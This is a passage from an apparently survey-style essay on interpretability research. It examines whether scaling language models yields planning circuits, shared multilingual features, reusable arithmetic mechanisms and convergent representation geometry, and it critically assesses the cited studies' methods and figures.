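Planning features such as those for "accountant" influence the choice of "an" mostly through intermediate features for the article, rather than directly because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and it lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. A model might also store "an accountant" as a single unit, but that explanation is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left".

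The circuit uses a hidden variable, the upcoming noun, to choose an earlier word. It is less clear whether the circuit encodes the English rule, because the article depends on the sound of the next word, not on the profession. A network that had learned the rule would write "a chartered accountant", while one that had only linked accountants with "an" would write "an chartered accountant". Hanna and Ameisen did not test this. When they amplified the planning features in ordinary stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which may mean that the link between noun and article works only in certain contexts.

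### Rhyming couplets

Planning over a whole line of verse is harder. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing them made the line end in "habit" instead. These features also influenced the middle of the line, promoting the comparison that led up to the rabbit. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting the features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore met both conditions for planning, at least in these examples.

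Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Its circuit usually worked differently from Claude's. The model began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line and carry over features for the rhyming sound.

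To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and amplified those for another sound. Smaller models seldom switched to the new rhyme, but the larger ones did about 40% of the time. To test backward planning, they compared the second line written after this edit with the original second line. They removed the last word of each and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new sound. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the edited line, but it did so about equally often with both lines.

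The models showed some signs of shorter-range planning. In a few couplets, features for "night" were active before the model wrote "in the night". Amplifying such features in prose sometimes produced suitable lead-ins, such as "had a recurring dream", and did so more often in larger models. But in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the steered passages contained the target word, made sense up to that word, and had a lead-in adapted to it.

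The tasks also shared few mechanisms. In Spanish, where the article is "el" or "la" depending on the noun's gender, no model's recall of "la" exceeded 60%, and few planning features were active. In Chinese, a noun requires a particular measure word before it, much as English has "a loaf of bread". Swapping the planned nouns in ten Chinese sentences produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, and the rate generally rose with model size. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities", acquired one task at a time when a task is common and important enough for prediction. A model may even use several mechanisms within one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit traced on one version of a task often failed to account for the same model's behaviour on another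 version.

This counts against reading the size trend as the growth of a general ability to work backwards from a goal. A model with that ability could apply it to articles, rhymes and measure words alike, whereas the larger Qwen models had working circuits for more of the tasks than the smaller ones did. Claude 3.5 Haiku's better planning may be due to its size, but Anthropic has not published that, and its training also differs from Qwen's. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies the correct article even if the model predicted the wrong one.

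### Features shared between languages

A circuit that works in several languages is more general than one that works for a single phrase. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and much of the circuit was the same in all three. Shared features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while other features tracked the language and determined which language's word the model produced.

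The researchers could change each of these parts separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym of "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it produced the opposite of "hot". But the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the original prompt, so the edit may have captured only part of the mechanism.

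To measure sharing between languages more broadly, Anthropic's researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. They divided the number of features active in both languages by the number active in either. If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 300 features and have 200 in common, 400 are active in at least one version, and the score is 0.5. Unrelated paragraphs served as a baseline. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers, and Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The difference between the models was especially large when Chinese was paired with English or French, and a common alphabet cannot explain sharing in those pairs.

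Two models are not enough to establish a trend with size, particularly when their training may also have differed. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on five languages and scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the languages. In 12-layer models with 178 million parameters, features were fairly language-specific in the first layers, more widely shared in the middle and more specific again at the end. Llama-3.2-1B had the same pattern, but 4-layer models with 69 million parameters did not. These smallest models had also trained on simpler text, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. A shared middle region does not require a very large model, and size may mainly affect how much is shared.

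Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's shared features for largeness connected more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, and output in those languages relied more on additional language-specific features. But Harrasse and colleagues found the same shared middle layers in a model trained without any English, so sharing does not depend on English as the common language.

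A feature that responds to largeness in three languages is a good example of latent-variable structure. The swaps are stronger evidence, because they change one part of the computation while the others keep working. But the score that rose between Anthropic's two models measures only how many features are shared across languages. A model could share its features for barometers and storms across all its languages and still not encode that the barometer has no effect on the weather.

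### A digit table with many uses

Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuit for addition is a clearer case of reuse. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorised table to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the 1, as schools teach, but the features that Lindsey and colleagues traced do not work that way.

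The table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in passages that contain no addition sign. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year. Journals often publish one volume a year, so the model could get the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. When it completed a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3 with 27, features for 4 + 5 contributed to the result.

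This table comes closer to explanatory structure than the multilingual features do. It encodes how the last digit of a sum depends on the last digits of the numbers, and the model applies that dependency in tasks that look very different. It is less clear what would happen if the dependency changed. In base eight, 6 + 7 ends in 5 instead of 3, and a model that relied on memorisation would need a new table of 64 entries.

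Nikankin and colleagues (2025) described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extended this kind of account to comparing quantities. The addition circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced suggests that a heuristic that computes something narrow can still have quite general uses. They traced it in only one model, so it is not evidence of a trend with size.

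### General and specific information about a word

Abstraction might be expected to replace detail, so that a model that has learned what verbs have in common no longer needs to store much about each verb. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested this in six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words such as "walk" that can be nouns or verbs. They averaged each word's representations over its uses as a noun and over its uses as a verb, then split each average into parts:

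average for a word in a class = overall average + word part + class part + combination part

Suppose each representation were a single number: "walk" is 1 as a noun and 5 as a verb, and "talk" is 3 as a noun and 5 as a verb. The overall average is 3.5. "Walk" averages 3, which is 0.5 below that, and verbs average 5, which is 1.5 above it. Adding both differences to the overall average predicts 4.5 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 5, so the remaining 0.5 is specific to the combination of word and part of speech.

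At the deepest layers of the six models, the word part made up 66% to 85% of this structure, the class part 4% to 8%, and the combination part 10% to 25%. The combination part also contained information about the class. After Houghton and colleagues removed the word part and the direction common to all verbs, a probe could still tell noun uses from verb uses with 94% accuracy in the largest Pythia model. The models thus contain both general information about verbs and information about particular words used as verbs.

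Networks can represent specific detail even when the language has no irregularities. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which a word and its class contributed independently to the next token. Networks with a nonlinear layer still had a detectable combination part in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some apparent memorising of individual cases may therefore be a by-product of how networks compute.

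In the language models, the word part overlapped more with the class direction, relative to chance, as the representations became wider. This is weak evidence that larger models organise words differently, because the chance level falls with width. A random direction captures a smaller share of a vector with 2,048 dimensions than of one with 768. In every model, less than 0.7% of the word part lay along the class direction. These results also do not measure explanatory structure. "Verb" is a hidden category that helps to predict nearby words, but the decomposition does not test whether a model represents how those words depend on it.

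### How concentrated a circuit is

Other comparisons measure how much of a network a task requires. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The three tasks were tracking who gave something to whom, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling facts.

| Model | Heads removed, tracking names | Heads removed, repeated sequence | Heads removed, facts |
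|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the two families is much larger than the difference between sizes. Venkatesh attributes it to the design of attention. In Qwen2.5, groups of heads share some of their computation, so disabling a shared part affects six or seven heads at once. This also makes the counts hard to compare, because one removal does more damage in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data. Several of the critical heads in Qwen2.5 were in the first layer, where removing a head might disrupt many tasks besides the one under study.

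Within the Qwen2.5 family, the role of the first layer's attention heads in recalling facts did change with size. Disabling all of them cut accuracy on facts by 36% in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by 97% in the 1.5-billion model and 93% in the 7-billion model. The larger models appear to recall facts in a different way, rather than just adding to what the smallest one does.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the share of a network's connections needed for a task fell from about 30% in Pythia-70m to about 3% in Pythia-1.4b. Because the larger network has many more connections, 3% of its connections may still be more than 30% of the smaller network's. This result is not direct evidence about explanatory structure, because a compact circuit can hold a single memorised association as easily as a general rule.

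### From name frequency to actual size

It is easier to see whether simple strategies persist in a task where different strategies give different answers. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model might choose the name that appears more often in the training text, which is France, with 212 million mentions against 67 million for Brazil. It might always choose the name in a certain position, or it might compare the areas and correctly choose Brazil.

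Chan and colleagues followed four OLMo-2 models, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, through training and estimated which strategy best explained their answers. All four relied first on frequency and then on position, and the two smaller models never moved beyond these strategies. The 13-billion-parameter model began to rely on the actual areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. This is one of the clearest trends with size, although the evidence comes from the models' answers rather than from traced circuits.

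Training data could make up for a model's small size. Chan and colleagues also trained models with only 163 million parameters, which did not learn the comparison from natural text. When sentences stating such comparisons made up 0.1% of the training data, these models reached the final stage as well. But they kept some of the earlier habit, and even late in training they were more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name.

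Larger models may instead become better at choosing when to use their numerical knowledge and when to use surface cues. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* that, when asked which of two rivers is longer, models often contradicted their own estimates of the lengths. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, surface cues predicted the choice better than those estimates did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their numerical knowledge when it was more reliable, but the smaller ones did not. Asking for written reasoning made models of every size use the numbers more.

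### Why larger models add mechanisms

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these patterns. In the simplest case it considers, a network learns several tasks at once and has room for a limited number of features. The value of a feature is how often its task occurs multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. A fully trained network keeps the features with the highest values.

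Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and that successive features of each task reduce its error by amounts proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by how often the task appears, the first four features of the common task have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The first feature of the rare task has a value of 0.05, more than the common task's fifth, at 0.04. A network with room for four features will therefore learn nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. A network with room for five will learn the same four and the first feature of the rare task. In this setting, a larger network learns all the features a smaller one does, plus additional ones.

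Size also affects what a network retains between examples. Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for long periods and then presented many examples of it at once. Narrow networks learned a little each time, but training on the common tasks soon erased it. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that further training on them changed little, so what the networks learned about the rare task could accumulate.

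To test the account on language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with occasional examples of invented tasks. One task was to compare 100 arbitrary tokens by a hidden order, and another was a version of clock-face addition. Larger models learned rarer tasks and could answer combinations they had not seen in training. Their representations also contained more of the relevant features, such as a single direction along which the tokens lay in order. In the 20-million-parameter model, the weight changes from ordinary text often interfered with those for the comparison task, but in the 1-billion-parameter model they hardly did.

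These experiments are the best evidence so far that adding parameters can help a model learn a rule that generalises, and not only finer detail. A rule for clock-face addition that works on new pairs meets much of the definition of explanatory structure, though Huang and colleagues did not test whether the models could adapt to a different number of hours. The same account predicts that larger models will learn more rare associations, since learning an obscure phrase can lower the loss just as learning a rare rule can.

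The claim that larger models add mechanisms without discarding heuristics fits much of the other evidence. Models still favour "a" by default after learning to plan for "an", and Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate with a digit table. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the context together explain up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models assign to words. The small remainder may include the cases that depend on reasoning.

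The claim is too strong as a general law, though. Networks that grok become simpler when a rule replaces memorised examples, the mechanism for recalling facts in Qwen2.5 changed between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the position habit weakened in the larger OLMo-2 models. An old heuristic probably remains where it still helps prediction and takes few resources to keep.

The account also helps explain why size made no difference in Detkov and Thomson's artificial worlds. While the intermediate states were visible, a rule connecting the steps would not have lowered the loss much further, so a larger network was no more likely to encode it. When learning a rare task would lower the loss, Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of it may take fewer resources than building a larger model.

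## Whether the geometry of representations changes with size

Comparing the geometry of models' representations, meaning which inputs each model places close together and which it places far apart, is quicker than tracing their circuits. Interpreting a change in geometry is harder than measuring it, since word counts alone can arrange months in a circle and years along a curve.

### Larger models that grow more alike

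Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that different kinds of neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that larger models and more varied data and tasks drive this convergence. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things, and likens pictures and sentences to those shadows.

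Huh and colleagues compared two networks by giving them the same items and finding each item's nearest neighbours in each network. The score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common, so it is 0.4 if four out of ten are the same. The networks can take different kinds of input, such as a picture for a vision model and its caption for a language model.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented pictures more similarly. Language models that predicted text better also represented Wikipedia captions more like vision models represented the matching pictures, and more detailed captions increased this similarity. However, the similarity score between language and vision models reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement. The better models also differed in ways other than parameter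 count, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size.

Huh and colleagues give two reasons to expect size to affect geometry. If there is a best possible representation, a network with more parameters can come closer to it, and larger networks may have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. They expect representations to converge whatever the architecture, which conflicts with the view that architecture and data determine the geometry.

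### The endpoint is a table of PMI values

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which one can calculate where the convergence ends. This world is a sequence of distinct events. Every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, and neither loses any information. A network sees two observations and has to judge whether they come from nearby moments or from random ones. The best possible network gives observations a and b vectors whose inner product is

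⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

where c is a constant. Each picture corresponds to one event, so pictures have the same PMI values as events, and so do descriptions. A vision model and a language model would therefore arrive at the same table, which Huh and colleagues say represents "certain pairwise statistics" of the world. As a check on real data, they showed that co-occurrences of colours in images and in text lead to roughly the same arrangement of colours.

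As the barometer example showed, the same PMI values are consistent with several causal structures, so the two models could agree perfectly even if neither encodes whether forcing the mercury down causes a storm.

Models can therefore converge on the statistics of the world without converging on explanations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes the table as a "statistical skeleton of reality" and says that a model that has it has what Huh and colleagues call a world model. This reading is slightly too broad, because they use the term for knowledge of the whole probability distribution over events, and the table covers only pairs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations, and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would need to consider what models do with their representations.

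A large language model could encode much more than the table, but its agreement with other models would not be evidence of that. Huh and colleagues offer the table as one candidate for the endpoint, and their derivation does not cover next-token prediction or captions that omit part of the image.

### Corrections for width, depth and captions

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two effects that make larger models look more alike.

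The first is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. With a limited number of test items, even unrelated representations are somewhat similar by chance. For measures that compare the whole geometry, this chance similarity grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items. Nearest-neighbour scores are less affected. On average, two unrelated networks share k/(n − 1) of each item's k neighbours whatever their width, or 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,001 items.

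The second effect is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting inflation that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the bound is about a quarter larger for the deeper pair.

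They correct for both effects by shuffling the items so that, for example, each picture is paired with the wrong caption. They recalculate the score over many shuffles and set the zero point near the top of these shuffled scores. If the reported score is the best match between layers, they repeat the whole search on each shuffle. After this correction, the convergence in the overall geometry largely disappeared. Vision and language models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

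*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also found that larger vision models generally showed more agreement under a tolerant standard of comparison, but that this pattern weakened as the standard became stricter.

Captions cause another problem, because one person may mention the dog in a picture and another the park. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) separates this source of noise from the agreement between models. Raw agreement is the product of the corrected agreement and a reliability factor, which is lower when a single caption gives a noisier measurement. For captioned pictures and one fixed vision model, the results were:

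| Language model | Raw agreement | Reliability | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.655 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 |

The larger model appears to agree less with the vision model in the raw figures, but slightly more in the corrected ones. On captioned videos, a 43-fold increase in parameters barely changed the corrected figure, which went from 0.548 to 0.546.

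Size had a clearer effect in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares 23 models in a space based on how their activations affect their output. Similarity in late layers rose by 0.052 for each tenfold increase in parameters, mostly below about a billion parameters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the test data as well as the model, so model capacity alone is unlikely to explain why representations align.

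### Broad agreement and local disagreement

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) reports measurements that seem at first to contradict Gröger and colleagues. Wu and Khosla gave sentences to 16 language models, ranked all pairs of sentences by distance in each model, and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, about 0.31 over pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 20%, and near 0.10 over pairs within the nearest 0.5%. Two models may both place a sentence about tax far from one about frogs, but differ in which of several sentences about tax they place closest together.

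Gröger and colleagues looked at which kind of agreement remains after correction and whether it grows with capability, while Wu and Khosla looked at the distances at which a given pair of models agrees. Wu and Khosla caution that stronger global agreement does not mean that global agreement grows faster with capability. The low local agreement they found fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that models share neighbours but not local distances. Part of the gap between local and global agreement may be statistical, because nearby pairs vary less in distance, and the same noise lowers a correlation more when there is less variation.

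Wu and Khosla also tested which aspects of a sentence the agreement between models depends on. They gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions, then measured how far the correlation fell. Changes of logical scope, such as from "not all" to "none", lowered it substantially more than changes to who did what to whom. Explanatory structure depends on such roles, since "the drought caused the fire" and "the fire caused the drought" differ only in which event is the cause. The geometry that models share may contain little information about these roles. However, Wu and Khosla averaged the activations over all the words in a sentence, which could hide a difference that the models do encode.

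### Geometry organised for prediction

Distances between activations are also partly arbitrary. If one layer multiplied a coordinate by ten and the next layer divided it by ten, the network would give the same output, but the distances between its activations would change. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) therefore measured distances between next-token probabilities instead. Among ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the rankings of these distances had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for activations in the middle layers. Models that predict the same text accurately have to assign similar probabilities, but their activations can be arranged differently.

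*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Weilun Xu, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested whether activations are arranged to suit the output. A language model's last step multiplies its final vector by the unembedding matrix to give every token a score, and the directions this step relies on form the readout subspace. Xu introduced Subspace PGA, which measures whether the distances between representations in a layer match this subspace better than they match random subspaces of the same size.

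A small example shows how a model can lose this match without losing the information. Suppose three contexts have positions 0, 1 and 2 along a direction that the readout uses, and 0, 10 and 0 along one that it ignores:

| Pair of contexts | Distance along the readout direction | Distance in the whole space |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 10.05 |
| Second and third | 1 | 10.05 |
| First and third | 2 | 2 |

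The first and third contexts are furthest apart when measured by the readout but closest together in the whole space. Removing the direction that the readout ignores makes the two sets of distances match again.

Xu found something similar in Pythia models. In the three smallest, with 70 to 410 million parameters and at most 1,024 dimensions, late-layer representations gradually lost their alignment with the readout while predictions were still improving. The four larger models, with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and at least 2,048 dimensions, kept this alignment throughout training. In the small models, a few dominant directions had turned away from the readout, and removing them restored the alignment. Size therefore affected how the geometry was organised, but the small models still contained the predictive structure. The larger models had both more dimensions and more parameters, so the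 comparison cannot separate the effects of width and parameter count.

In November 2026 Xu replaced the preprint of this study with a different paper, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026). It leaves out the result about size and gives a reason to be careful with distances between representations. After "She poured the milk into the", the words "cup" and "glass" might be equally likely. Raising the score for "cup" by 0.5 and lowering the score for "glass" by 0.5 changes their probabilities from 50% each to 73% and 27%. The same changes to the scores of two very unlikely words would have almost no effect. Two representations can therefore be close together and still lead to different predictions.

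Even a perfect match between the geometry and the readout would not show whether a model encodes correlations or explanations. Suppose one network encodes only how strongly falling barometers correlate with storms, and another encodes how both depend on air pressure. They could give the same probabilities for ordinary weather reports, so a geometry organised for those predictions could be the same in both. The networks would differ on unusual reports, such as one of someone pushing the mercury down by hand. Late layers may be a particularly poor place to look for the difference. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found that the angles between representations in those layers reflect how similar the models' predictions are.

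### Beliefs about a hidden state

Researchers can more easily tell what a geometry encodes if they control the hidden variable. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, used one with three states and the symbols A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces the symbol that matches the state it is now in (A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075.

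An ideal observer gives each state a probability and updates it after every symbol. The observer starts at one third for each state, and an A raises the probability of state 1 to 0.85. If a B follows, the observer first allows for a possible move between states, which gives probabilities of 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. Multiplying these by each state's chance of producing a B gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009, and dividing by their total gives the new probabilities, 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

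| Symbols so far | Belief in states 1, 2 and 3 | Chance that the next symbol is A, B or C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| A | 0.85, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.67, 0.16, 0.16 |
| A, A | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.76, 0.12, 0.12 |
| A, B | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.15 |
| B, A | 0.59, 0.36, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 |

Each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that can arise form a fractal pattern inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues had earlier found that a linear probe can recover this pattern from the final layer of a transformer trained to predict the symbols.

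Farrugia-Roberts tracked the pattern during the training of 16 transformers with 142,000 parameters each. Over 10 million steps, the probe's error fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in training reduced it by about the same factor. The prediction error fell similarly. The number of parameters stayed fixed, but longer training also meant more data because every step used new sequences.

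This is the clearest case of latent-variable structure growing with scale. The correct belief is known for every sequence, so the probe's error can be measured exactly, which isn't possible for most hidden quantities in ordinary text. The improvement also appears at many points along each training run, while most comparisons of model size use only a few models.

In one transformer that Farrugia-Roberts trained for 100 million steps, however, the error eventually rose again and then began to level off. A network of limited size cannot represent the ideal beliefs exactly, so training may have been moving it towards a slightly different encoding. For example, if an encoding moves along a line from 10 towards 0 and the ideal is at 1, its distance from the ideal falls to zero and then rises towards 1. A simple model of this kind reproduces the general shape of the error curve but not the exact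 numbers.

The beliefs in this process are also hard to separate from the predictions. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state 1), and the same formula holds for B and C with their own states. These three probabilities determine the beliefs, so the probe may be detecting little more than an improving prediction. A better test would use a process in which some different beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. To test for explanatory structure, one could change how often the process leaves state 1 and see whether the network could adjust that one probability and keep the rest.

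The geometry of real language models develops less smoothly. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely representations spread across the available dimensions in OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. Pretraining had three phases, and the spread did not change in the same direction in all of them.

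### Tree-likeness

If larger models represented hierarchies more clearly, distances between their representations might become more like distances along the branches of a tree. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, using a measure called Gromov hyperbolicity. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. Each split gives a sum of the distances within its two pairs, and the score for the four points is half the difference between the two largest sums.

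Suppose a and b are twigs on one branch and c and d are twigs on another. Twigs on the same branch are 2 apart and twigs on different branches are 4 apart. The three sums are 4, 8 and 8, so the score is 0, as it is for any tree. The corners of a square with sides of 1 have sums of 2, 2 and 2.83, which gives a score of 0.41. Dividing each score by the largest distance between points makes scores comparable between models. The largest distance in the square is 1.41, so its score becomes 0.29.

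Yang and colleagues computed this score for the tokens of prompts about mathematics, code, common sense and truthfulness, in ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A lower score means a more tree-like layer:

| Comparison | Difference in median score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base models, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | −0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 mathematics models, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | +0.035 |
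| Highest and lowest of six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from middle to final layers | −0.319 to −0.446 |

The number of parameters made much less difference than the model's family and specialisation or layer depth. The larger base model's representations were less tree-like on mathematics and code but more tree-like on the other two kinds of prompt.

However, the reported scores do not fit the definition. With ordinary straight-line distances, four points can score at most 0.29, the value for a square, yet the median in the middle layers is above 0.99. Yang and colleagues must have calculated or scaled the score differently from how they describe it. If the only difference is a constant factor, the comparisons still hold, but otherwise it is unclear what they measure. Even a clear trend with model size would not have shown whether the structure is correlational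 or explanatory, because Nava and Wyart derived tree-like arrangements of concepts from co-occurrence alone.

### A claim that size restructures reasoning

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) argues that scale "restructures" reasoning differently in each domain. Anderson recorded final-layer activations while two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote more than 25,000 step-by-step solutions, then counted how many dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in those activations.

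| Domain | Dimensions, 8 billion parameters | Dimensions, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |

Anderson describes the change in legal reasoning as "crystallization", in which the reasoning becomes compact and repeatable. Anderson concludes that the geometry of reasoning in mathematics and science does not change with model size.

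The repeated figure of 501 may come from a ceiling in the calculation. Two domains are unlikely to need exactly the same number of dimensions in the smaller model, and mathematics is unlikely to need exactly that number again in a larger one. A program that computed only the first 500 dimensions, for example, might return 501 whenever these fell short of 95%. The mathematics figures could then hide a large change, and the true fall in law could be greater than the reported 45%.

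Anderson's ratio of global to local dimensions in law is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. Anderson reports that the ratio fell from about 10 to about 1, but puts the local dimension at roughly 20 to 25 for both models. With 501 global dimensions in the smaller model and 274 in the larger one, the ratios should be at least 20 and 11.

Comparing two models also cannot establish a sharp transition, because any difference between them would fit a gradual trend equally well. These two models come from different releases, so they differ in training as well as size. Anderson measured activations while each model wrote its own solutions. If the larger model writes legal answers in a more standard format, its activations will vary less even if it reasons about law the same way as the smaller one. A better comparison would use several model sizes from one release and have every model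 read the same solutions.
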